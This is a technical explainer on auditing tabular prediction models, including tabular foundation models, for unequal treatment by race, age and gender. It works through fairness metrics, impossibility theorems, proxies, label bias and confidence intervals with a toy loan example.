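# Auditing tabular prediction models for unequal treatment by race, age and gender

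## Tables, sensitive features and what an audit measures

Many decisions about people now start with a model's prediction from a row of a table. A bank predicts who will repay a loan, a hospital predicts which patients will be readmitted within a month, and a tax office predicts which returns understate income. The tables often record race, age or gender, and they usually have other columns that correlate with these. A fairness audit measures how much a model's predictions differ between groups of people.

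An audit can measure unequal treatment in several ways, and the results can disagree. One model, tested once on 200 people, can show a gap of 22 percentage points on one measure and 5 on another, and the two gaps can suggest opposite complaints.

The kind of model also matters. Auditors developed their methods on models fitted to a single table. Over the past two years, tabular foundation models have overtaken those models in accuracy on most benchmarks. Developers train a tabular foundation model once, and it can then make predictions on new tables.

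### The parts of a loan table

Here is a toy version of what a lender might hold.

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Weekly hours | Group | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,000 | 6 | 40 | A | yes |
| 2 | 23,000 | 1 | 22 | B | no |
| 3 | 35,000 | 9 | 24 | B | yes |
| 4 | 29,000 | 2 | 40 | A | no |
| 5 | 31,000 | 4 | 24 | B | ? |

Each row is a person and each column is a fact about them. The last column is the label, the outcome the lender wants to predict. The first four applicants' loans have ended, so the lender knows whether they were repaid. The lender doesn't know this for applicant 5, so a model uses the rest of that row to calculate a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment.

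The lender then picks a threshold. An applicant with a score of 0.62 gets the loan if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. Most of the figures in an audit are based on these yes-or-no decisions, so they depend on both the model and the threshold. A lender can change nearly all of these figures by moving the threshold, without changing the model.

The group column records a sensitive feature, a characteristic such as race, age or gender that should not lead to unequal treatment. Real tables rarely divide people into just two groups, so the auditor has to create them. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested models on US census survey data. They split age at 25 and, for race, kept only White and Black respondents. Those choices are workable, but a model that performed badly for people over 60 could still pass the age test.

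A model can still treat groups unequally when the group column is left out. In the toy table, everyone in group B works part time, so a model trained without the group column could infer it from weekly hours. A column that reveals the group in this way is called a proxy. A combination of columns can also be a proxy, even if none of them reveals the group alone.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) describes a real case involving 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression that excluded the sensitive columns still gave a marginalised subgroup favourable predictions at only 0.67 times the comparison group's rate. A neural network on the same data was more accurate, but its ratio was even lower, at 0.58. Unless a gap like this is due to chance, it must come from proxies, because the predictions could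 not vary with the subgroup if the remaining columns carried no information about it. The ratio does not show which columns produced the gap. They might be income and debts, which a lender has good reason to consider, or something closer to a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

### Models that somebody fits to one table

The conventional approach builds a fresh model for every table. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

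$$P(\text{repaid} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_m x_m)}}$$

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the labels in the table most probable. An auditor can then inspect the weights. For example, a large positive weight on weekly hours gives part-time workers lower scores than otherwise similar full-time workers.

Gradient-boosted trees are harder to interpret and usually more accurate. A decision tree puts each row through a series of yes-or-no questions (is income above 30,000? has the applicant held the job for two years?) and outputs a number. The boosting algorithm builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. This was the leading method for tabular data for about two decades.

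Either way, fitting produces a fixed function. The lender can delete the old loan records and applicant 5 will still get the same score tomorrow, so auditing the model means auditing that one function.

### Models that read the table at prediction time

A tabular foundation model skips the fitting. The user hands the network the labelled rows, called context rows, together with an unlabelled query row, and gets back a probability for each possible label. In the toy table, applicants 1 to 4 are the context and applicant 5 is the query. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, write the prediction as

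$$q_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, D_{\text{context}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's internal weights, which stay the same for every table. Those weights come from pretraining. The developer draws a table from a generator, splits it into context and query rows, hides the query labels, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p}\left[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{query}} \mid x_{\text{query}}, D_{\text{context}})\right]$$

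The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the label the developer hid. TabICLv2 was trained this way on roughly 35 million tables.

Over that many tables, the network comes to approximate a quantity from Bayesian statistics, the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, D_{\text{context}}) = \int p(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D_{\text{context}})\, d\phi$$

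Here $\phi$ ranges over all the processes by which the generator might have produced the table. Computing the integral exactly would require averaging the predictions of all these processes, each weighted by how plausible the context rows make it. The network instead approximates the answer from the context and query rows in one forward pass, a single run through its layers.

Most pretraining tables are artificial. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical generator. For each table, it draws a random causal graph (nodes connected by arrows) and assigns the columns and the label to nodes. It then computes each node's value from the nodes that point to it, using randomly chosen functions such as small neural networks and tree ensembles. About a quarter of the tables get missing values in patterns meant to resemble real ones, such as a lab result that exists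 only for patients with a certain diagnosis. A filter discards tables if a small tree ensemble can't reliably predict the label better than a constant guess.

Each column in a synthetic pretraining table is a node in a random graph, with no real-world meaning such as gender or race. A network that has seen only these tables cannot have learned associations about women or any ethnic group, so any link between group and repayment in its predictions must come from the user's context rows. Pretraining may still affect the predictions in more general ways, such as how strongly the network extrapolates from a group with only a few context rows. This reasoning does not apply to every model, because TabDPT uses real tables in pretraining and some designs also take in column names.

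Kumo Tabular's forward pass has two stages. An encoder relates the cells within each column and within each row, and compresses every row into a list of numbers. A second network then relates each query row to the context rows, weighting some more heavily than others, and produces the probabilities. Query rows do not draw on one another, so applicant 5's score can depend on every loan in the context but not on who else applied that day.

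An audit of a tabular foundation model tests the network together with its context rows. Two lenders using identical weights can have different gaps between groups if their context rows differ. A lender can also change all its scores without retraining the model, by adding last month's loans to the context.

Kumo Tabular averages 8 or 16 forward passes instead of relying on one, because column order and the scaling of the numbers affect its computation. Each pass makes those choices differently. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that can predict straight from context rows, but its default deployment fine-tunes eight copies on the user's table and combines them, which is a partial return to fitting. Two audits of Mitra-v2 could easily test different models, depending on which mode each auditor ran.

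According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), skipping the fitting shifts computation to prediction time, where it grows with the square of the number of context rows. The paper also notes that any column can serve as the target. An auditor can therefore quickly check for proxies by making the group column the target and seeing how well the other columns predict it.

### The current models, and why they are displacing trees

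TabPFN, TabICLv2, Mitra-v2 and Kumo Tabular are all models trained on artificial tables. TabPFN, now from the company Prior Labs, is the longest-running family. Its first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the current one takes a million rows, according to the company's report *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026). TabICLv2, from the French research institute INRIA and the company Probabl, came out in February 2026 with its pretraining code and table generator open to anyone. Mitra-v2 is from Amazon. The newest is NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular, from November 2026, whose largest version ranks first on eight benchmarks, ahead of TabPFN-3.5 on several of them.

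Tabular foundation models are displacing boosted trees because they are more accurate and need little or no tuning. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 won 91% of its comparisons with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method and the strongest conventional entry. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous version had already beaten boosted trees that got eight hours of tuning, on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) tested Google's TabFM on a task from accounting research, predicting how firms' earnings will change in the next year. TabFM was more accurate than every tree-based model in the comparison, though several of those were faster.

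The lead does not hold on every kind of table. *TabPFN-3.5* itself reports that conventional neural networks, after tuning and ensembling, still did best on very large tables and on tables where the test rows come from a later period than the labelled rows or from a subgroup absent from them, such as a new hospital. Much of that disadvantage disappears below 100,000 rows. Accuracy is also separate from fairness. Kenfack and colleagues found that gaps between groups were about as large in these models as in boosted trees.

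### One model, two groups, several answers

Suppose the lender tests its model on 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and somehow knows which of them are qualified, meaning they would repay. The model selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in group A and 10 of the other 50. In group B, it selects 21 of the 30 qualified people and 7 of the other 70.

| | A, qualified | A, not qualified | B, qualified | B, not qualified |
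|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 | 10 | 21 | 7 |
| Refused | 10 | 40 | 9 | 63 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified, here 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B. Each measure in the next table is a ratio computed from these eight counts. In the notation, $Y = 1$ means a person is qualified, $\hat Y = 1$ means they are selected, and $G$ is their group.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B | Gap |
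|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = g)$ | 50/100 = 0.50 | 28/100 = 0.28 | 0.22 |
| True positive rate | $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = g)$ | 40/50 = 0.80 | 21/30 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0, G = g)$ | 10/50 = 0.20 | 7/70 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | $P(Y = 1 \mid \hat Y = 1, G = g)$ | 40/50 = 0.80 | 21/28 = 0.75 | 0.05 |

Three summary figures recur throughout the literature. In the form that Kenfack and colleagues use, they are:

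$$\text{demographic parity difference} = |0.50 - 0.28| = 0.22$$

$$\text{equal opportunity difference} = |0.80 - 0.70| = 0.10$$

$$\text{equalized odds difference} = \max\left(|0.80 - 0.70|,\ |0.20 - 0.10|\right) = 0.10$$

Demographic parity compares selection rates across groups, equal opportunity compares true positive rates, and equalized odds takes the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. For each metric, a gap of zero means parity.

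The two measures give very different results when the gaps are counted in people. To match group A's selection rate, the lender would have to approve 22 more people from group B. To match group A's true positive rate of 80%, it would have to approve 3 more qualified people from group B, since the model already selects 21 of that group's 30 qualified applicants and 80% of 30 is 24. An advocate for group B could cite the first number and a spokesperson for the lender could cite the second, and both would be quoting the audit correctly.

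Precision, the share of selected people who would repay, is 80% in group A and 75% in group B. A reader who looked only at precision might conclude that the lender was slightly easier on group B. Overall accuracy is also higher for group B, with correct predictions for 84 of its 100 members, against 80 in group A. When base rates differ, as they do here, it is generally impossible to close all the gaps at once.

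### Scores and calibration

The measures so far ignore the scores and look only at decisions. Calibration within groups concerns the scores themselves. It holds when, in every group, people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be qualified 70% of the time, and likewise for every other score $s$:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = g) = s \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } g$$

The counts above do not determine the scores, so suppose the model gives 0.8 to everyone it selects and 0.2 to everyone it refuses. The scores are then exactly right for group A, where 40 of the 50 selected people and 10 of the 50 refused people are qualified. They are too high on both sides of the threshold for group B, even though the model selects a much smaller share of that group. Only 75% of the people in group B with a score of 0.8 are qualified, and only 9 of the 72 with a score of 0.2 are, or 12.5%.

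A lender that sets interest rates from the scores might care about this more than any of the decision rates. An applicant with a mistakenly high score could get a cheap loan and then fail to repay it.

### Similar names, different numbers

Software can add to the confusion because libraries compute similarly named metrics differently. Fairlearn, a widely used open-source library, defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. With more than two groups, it computes each gap as the highest group rate minus the lowest. AIF360, a similar toolkit from IBM, has an average odds difference, which subtracts group A's rates from group B's and averages the two signed results. On the loan example it gives −0.10, which looks like agreement.

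If the model selected 21 of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 7, B's false positive rate would rise to 0.30. The false positive gap would become +0.10 and the true positive gap would stay at −0.10, so their average would be zero. Fairlearn's figure would still be 0.10. An auditor who used only the signed average would report perfect parity, even though the model rejects a larger share of qualified applicants in group B than in the other group and approves a larger share of unqualified ones.

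Ratios cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines the demographic parity ratio as the lowest selection rate divided by the highest, which is 0.56 in the example. Alcarva's 0.67 is a ratio of this type. When selection is rare, the difference between groups can look negligible even though the ratio shows a large gap. If a scholarship goes to 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.5.

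Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* lists independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact as other names for demographic parity. Disparate impact is also a term in US discrimination law, where a number alone is not enough to establish it. If a model predicts an amount, such as a credit limit, there is no selection rate to compare, so an auditor can compare each group's average prediction instead.

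The equal opportunity difference also depends on which outcome the analyst calls positive. If the lender's model predicts default instead of repayment, the true positive rate is the share of future defaulters that the model flags, which is 40 of 50 in group A and 63 of 70 in group B. The equal opportunity difference is again 0.10, but it now describes people who would not have repaid rather than people who would have. With other counts, the two differences could also differ in size. The demographic parity difference is the same under either convention.

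### From a gap to a judgement

An audit can measure a gap of 0.22 in selection rates, but calling it discrimination also requires claims about what caused the gap and whether anything justifies it. The same gap could have different causes. The model may use the group column directly or infer group membership from a proxy. The groups may differ in income and debt, and the model may be picking that up correctly. The labels may also reflect past treatment by the lender. If the lender used to charge group B higher interest, more of its members will have defaulted, and the lender will have caused part of the difference in base rates. With only 100 people in each group, some of the gap may also be due to chance.

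The available data limit which measures an auditor can compute. To calculate selection rates, an auditor needs only the decisions and the groups. Calculating precision also requires outcomes for the people who got loans, which the lender will eventually have. True and false positive rates must also include the people the lender turned down, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. In the example, the bottom row of counts, 122 people out of 200, would normally be blank. Researchers avoid this problem by testing on datasets where everyone has a label, but auditors of working systems often cannot.

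A gap of zero does not show that a model is fair either. The lender could reduce its demographic parity difference to zero by keeping its decisions for group A and approving 50 people from group B at random. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 0.50, but on average only 15 of the 50 people approved from group B would be qualified, six fewer than before.

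## What can be proved about group gaps

When two groups have different base rates, certain measures cannot all be equal across them. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds whether the predictions come from boosted trees, a tabular foundation model or a human loan officer. An auditor can therefore know before running a test that some gaps will appear.

### Precision against error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked precision, base rate and the two error rates in one equation. Take a group of $N$ people of whom a share $p$ are qualified, and write FNR for the false negative rate, the share of qualified people the model refuses. The numbers of qualified and unqualified people it selects are

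$$TP = pN(1 - FNR), \qquad FP = (1-p)N \cdot FPR$$

Precision (PPV in the formulas) is $TP/(TP+FP)$, which rearranges to $FP = TP \cdot (1-PPV)/PPV$. Substituting the two expressions above and dividing by $(1-p)N$ gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Now suppose a lender's model has a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups. The last two factors multiply to 0.3, so the false positive rate is $0.3 \times p/(1-p)$. That is 0.30 for a base rate of 0.5, and about 0.13 for a base rate of 0.3. With 100 people in each group, the counts look like this:

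| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 35 | 21 |
| Unqualified and selected | 15 | 9 |
| Precision | 35/50 = 0.70 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| False negative rate | 15/50 = 0.30 | 9/30 = 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 15/50 = 0.30 | 9/70 ≈ 0.13 |

The lender can close the remaining gap, in false positive rates, only by opening one in precision or false negative rates. To raise group B's false positive rate to 0.30 with the same false negative rate, it would have to approve 21 unqualified people instead of 9, and precision in that group would fall to 0.5. To lower group A's false positive rate to 0.13 at the same precision, it would have to refuse 35 of the 50 qualified applicants instead of 15. Moving a shared threshold doesn't help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots the error rates of a calibrated score for groups with these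 same base rates, and the gap remains at every threshold.

In lending, a false positive is a loan that the applicant will not repay, which benefits the applicant at least briefly. Chouldechova studied scores that predict reoffending, such as COMPAS, where a false positive can mean a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended. In that setting, the group with the higher base rate bears more of these mistakes.

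The three rates can match if base rates are equal, if the classifier is perfect, or if every person the lender approves is qualified. The usual summary of this result omits the third case, in which precision is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, and the false negative rates can match too. A lender that approves only near-certain repayers could come close to this, but it would turn away many good applicants from both groups.

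### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. It concerns two conditions, calibration within groups and balance. Balance means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people.

Suppose a score meets all these conditions. At every score level, calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of qualified people, so the group's average score equals its base rate. Let $x$ be the average score of unqualified people and $y$ the average score of qualified people. Balance makes $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

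$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

For group A this is $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$, and for group B it is $0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3$. The two lines cross only at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, where every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. So the conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Equal base rates don't guarantee that a score meets the conditions, but a lender can then always meet them by giving everyone the base rate as their score, which is no use for choosing between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

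How big must the gaps be? Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole. They add up the imbalance between groups ($\delta_B$) and the miscalibration between groups ($\delta_C$), with more weight where both groups are well represented, and show that

$$\delta_B + \delta_C = \text{MSE} \times \left[P(G = A \mid Y = 1) - P(G = A \mid Y = 0)\right]$$

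MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. In the table above, calibrated scores would be 0.7 for everyone selected, 0.3 for the people refused in group A and about 0.13 for those refused in group B. Their MSE is 0.176. Group A makes up 62.5% of qualified people and 41.7% of unqualified people, so the total comes to about 0.037. The scores are calibrated, so all of it must come from imbalance. Qualified people have an average score of 0.58 in group A and 0.53 in group B, and unqualified people average 0.42 and 0.20.

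If base rates stay the same, halving the squared error halves the total. But the total is a sum of signed terms, so large gaps in opposite directions can cancel. When Elzayn and Goldin tried the correction methods in Fairlearn and AIF360 on benchmark data, methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and the total also tended to grow.

The theorem is about yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample for amounts, such as earnings or a credit limit. The outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is given only which half each person falls in, so it predicts 0.25 or 0.75. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, so the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. The predictions are far from perfect, but they are both calibrated and balanced. The example is contrived, and under fairly natural extra assumptions the impossibility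 also holds for amounts.

### Average scores and selection rates

The step about calibration in that proof has a consequence of its own. If a score is calibrated within groups, then

$$E[S \mid G = A] - E[S \mid G = B] = p_A - p_B$$

If a model is calibrated within each group, the gap in average score equals the gap in base rates, here 0.20. A lender that wants equal average scores has to give up calibration or change the base rates.

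The gap in selection rates can be much larger or smaller than the gap in average scores. Suppose a lender's model has no useful information beyond the group, so it gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. Both scores are calibrated. With a threshold of 0.4, the lender approves all of group A and nobody from group B, and with a threshold of 0.2, it approves everyone.

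Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is $p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR$, so if both error rates match across groups, the difference in selection rates is

$$(p_A - p_B)(TPR - FPR)$$

If a model has the same true and false positive rates in two groups, their selection rates are equal only if their base rates are equal or the model selects qualified and unqualified people equally often. With a true positive rate of 0.7, a false positive rate of 0.2 and base rates that differ by 0.20, the selection rates differ by 0.10. For this reason, Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends checking base rates before relying on demographic parity.

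### Why a general-purpose model has no gap of its own

Suppose three lenders use the same tabular foundation model, with the same weights. In the first lender's context rows, 50% of group A and 30% of group B repaid. In the second lender's rows the figures are reversed, and in the third's both are 40%. If the model's scores are calibrated within groups for each lender's applicants, and those applicants resemble the context rows, the average score is 20 percentage points higher for group A at the first lender, 20 points higher for group B at the second, and the same for both groups at the third. A model that predicts accurately reproduces whatever group difference is in its context rows, so a gap can't be reported for the weights alone. If a vendor advertises a demographic parity difference of 0.05, that number depends on the tables in the vendor's test as much as on the model.

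Real models are not perfectly accurate, but Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, showed that the argument survives some error. They define the calibration gap as the average distance between a person's score and the actual rate of positive outcomes among members of the same group with that score. For squared error, they proved that

$$\text{calibration gap} \le 4\sqrt{L(f) - L^*}$$

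where $L(f)$ is the model's error and $L^*$ is the lowest error achievable using every column and the group. They also proved that as the excess error shrinks, the gap in average scores cannot fall much below a level that the base rates set. Liu and colleagues had models fitted to a single table in mind, but the bound holds for any score, however someone computed it, so it covers tabular foundation models as well.

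The bound is loose. An excess error of 0.0001 guarantees a calibration gap of at most 0.04, but an excess of 0.01 guarantees only 0.40, which is close to no guarantee. Nobody knows $L^*$ for a real table, either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on census and court data, however, models trained with no fairness constraint were fairly close to calibrated for many different groupings, including groupings based on attributes the model was not given.

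The weights can still affect how far a model's predictions depart from the group difference in its context rows. If group B supplies only 20 of 2,000 context rows, one network might pull that group's scores towards the pattern in group A and another might not. Such a departure would show up as miscalibration, which is a better basis than the raw gap for comparing models across tables.

### Deleting the sensitive column

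A lender might hope to avoid all this by leaving the group column out. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of proxies. The most accurate score from the remaining columns $x$ is

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \sum_g P(Y=1 \mid x, g)\, P(g \mid x)$$

The group is still there in the last factor, which is how strongly the other columns suggest each group.

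Suppose the groups are the same size and the only remaining column is weekly hours, which predicts the group correctly 90% of the time and has no other bearing on repayment. Applicants whose hours suggest group A get a score of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the others get 0.32. The average score is then 0.464 in group A and 0.336 in group B. Deleting the group column cut the gap from 0.20 to 0.128, so nearly two thirds of it remains. The scores are also no longer calibrated within groups, because among people with a score of 0.48, half of those in group A repay but only 30% of those in group B do.

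Deleting a protected attribute can also hurt the group it should protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from a Florida county, where women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. Women with a gender-blind risk score of 7 out of 10 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge using the score would therefore detain some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this.

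Removing the proxies too is more thorough, but it can leave the model unable to predict the outcome. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that predicts the outcome.

### Two causes, one set of numbers

All the measures so far depend only on how often groups, outcomes and predictions occur together. Hardt and colleagues showed that this is not always enough to tell an intuitively unfair score from an intuitively acceptable one, by constructing two situations where these frequencies are the same but their causes differ.

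In the profiling case, group membership affects whether people repay, and repayment shows up in their financial records. The table also has a column for the language spoken at home, which reveals the group but does not itself affect repayment. The most accurate score uses both the financial record and the language column, so some people get lower scores because of their group.

In the wealth case, group membership affects wealth, and a person's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth itself. Many people would find this score less objectionable, although someone might still object to the difference in wealth between groups.

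To make the cases match, Hardt and colleagues coded the two groups as +1 and −1. In the profiling case, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. The financial record is +1 for people who repay and −1 for those who don't, plus random noise, and the best score is the group code plus the record. In the wealth case, they gave wealth the same distribution in each group as that sum, and set the chance of repayment at wealth $w$ to $1/(1+e^{-2w})$. The joint distribution of group, repayment and score is then identical in the two cases, so selection rates, error rates, calibration and any other measure computed from these three quantities must be identical too.

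Seeing the other columns isn't enough to tell which causal explanation is correct. Both explanations can fit the same table of language, financial record and wealth, where wealth equals the sum of the other two. A tabular foundation model given only the numbers would return the same scores in either case.

This is one constructed example, and it doesn't show that real tables are usually so ambiguous. An auditor often knows things that are not in the data, such as that the bank recorded an applicant's wealth before it made the loan. Causal definitions of fairness rely on such knowledge. Hardt and colleagues describe their measure as a way to find concerns to investigate, and say that neither passing nor failing the test proves whether a model is fair.

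### Which measure should win

Since a lender usually cannot satisfy every measure, it has to choose, and researchers disagree about the choice.

Hardt and colleagues argue for equal error rates. Equalized odds and equal opportunity allow a perfect predictor even when base rates differ, while demographic parity would forbid it. They also argue that when a lender predicts poorly for a small group, a profit-maximizing rule puts the burden on qualified members of that group. Equal opportunity shifts that burden to the lender, giving it an incentive to reduce the burden by collecting better data.

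"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules, assuming it breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for demographic parity. But under the single threshold, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to get a loan than white applicants who would not have defaulted.

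Calibration is meant to ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone. Without it, Kleinberg and colleagues note, a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. But calibration is a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can still refuse nearly all black applicants by ignoring their incomes and credit histories. Liu and colleagues add that ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway, so using it as the standard of fairness largely means accepting the results of that training.

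Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the sensitive feature if it helps, and apply one threshold to everyone. A lender gains from approving someone with repayment probability $s$ when

$$s \cdot \text{gain} > (1-s) \cdot \text{loss}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}}$$

If a default costs 82 and a repaid loan earns 18, the break-even threshold for approving a loan is a 0.82 probability of repayment. Using a different threshold for each group would mean refusing some people while approving others who are less likely to repay.

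Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error rates because these depend on people far from the threshold, whose treatment nobody disputes. Suppose police begin arresting many low-risk people from one group for minor drug offences, and judges release them all. The group's false positive rate falls because it now counts more people who were correctly released, but the group is worse off. Worse predictions can also lower the rate. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of black defendants in the Florida data less accurate, false positive rates became equal only once those scores were barely better than chance. They conclude that the impossibility theorems mostly show conflicts between flawed criteria. In a longer journal version (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found that enforcing the popular definitions typically produces Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that some other policy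 does better on every goal considered.

The single-threshold argument is convincing if the risk estimates are good and mistakes cost about the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that it can fail when costs differ between people, when money is limited, or when one decision affects others, as in university admissions. The quality of the risk estimates also depends on the columns available. The neighbourhood bank applies a single threshold to a calibrated score, but it is at fault for leaving out income. An outside auditor may be unable to tell what data a lender could have collected but didn't.

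*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a fairness measure according to how the model will be used, which seems the most practical position. It favours equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further checks, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, would move away from formal definitions altogether, towards what Green calls substantive fairness.

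### When the labels are wrong

Error rates, precision and calibration are all calculated as if the recorded label were correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel call bias in the labels perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. For example, courts record arrests and convictions rather than crimes, and police who patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily will arrest more people there for the same offences.

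Suppose an employer wants to predict who will do good work, and its only labels are managers' ratings. In each group, 50 people out of 100 do good work, but the managers recognize all 50 in group A and only 30 in group B. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly has no gap in error rates and is perfectly calibrated when measured against those ratings. Measured against the actual work, its true positive rate is 100% in group A and 60% in group B. An audit that uses the ratings cannot find this gap, and predicting the ratings more accurately would not reduce it. A tabular foundation model with those ratings in its context rows would learn to repeat them.

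Adjusting the data to make the groups alike may not help either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalize the groups' base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked against data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

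The problem is less severe for some labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that in lending, a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict. That rules out most recording errors, though not the effects of the lender's own past treatment of a group. Errors in the input columns are easier to handle. If police arrest black people more often for the same drug offences, a model that has race as an input may learn to give black people's arrests less weight, if its labels are sound.

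An auditor who distrusts the labels can compare selection rates instead. This comparison assumes that the groups should have similar selection rates, and that assumption needs supporting evidence from outside the dataset.

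## Deciding whether a measured gap is real

An auditor usually tests a model on a sample of people, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. So before asking what caused a gap or whether it is acceptable, the auditor needs to know how much of it could be due to chance.

### An interval for the gap

Say a lender's model selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 10 of 50 from group B. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the gap is 0.10. Its standard error, roughly how much the gap varies from one sample to the next, is

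$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{1000} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{50}} \approx 0.058$$

Here $p$ is a group's selection rate and $n$ is its size. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from about −0.01 to 0.21. If many auditors drew fresh samples and built intervals this way, about 95% of them would contain the true gap. This interval contains zero, so the data are compatible with no gap, but they are equally compatible with a gap of 20 percentage points.

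Group B accounts for 94% of the variance of the measured gap, so testing even a million people from group A would barely narrow the interval. Testing 500 people from group B would narrow it to between 0.05 and 0.15, if the rates stayed the same. The auditor would need about 150 people from group B for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

Measures that use only part of each group are less certain. In the earlier loan example, with 100 people per group and selection rates of 0.50 and 0.28, the interval for the selection gap runs from 0.09 to 0.35. The gap in true positive rates was 0.10, but only 80 of the 200 people were qualified, so its interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30. Because that interval includes zero, the audit did not show that the model approves qualified applicants from the two groups at different rates, although it did show a gap in overall selection rates.

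The interval accounts only for chance variation in which people were in the test, not for wrong labels. With a tabular foundation model, it also leaves out variation in which context rows the lender loaded. An auditor can check the effect of that variation by redrawing the context rows and repeating the test.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off in the field is the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. If the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. Selection rates of 0.20 and 0.30 fail the rule because their ratio is 0.67. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is a valid way to choose people for the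 job.

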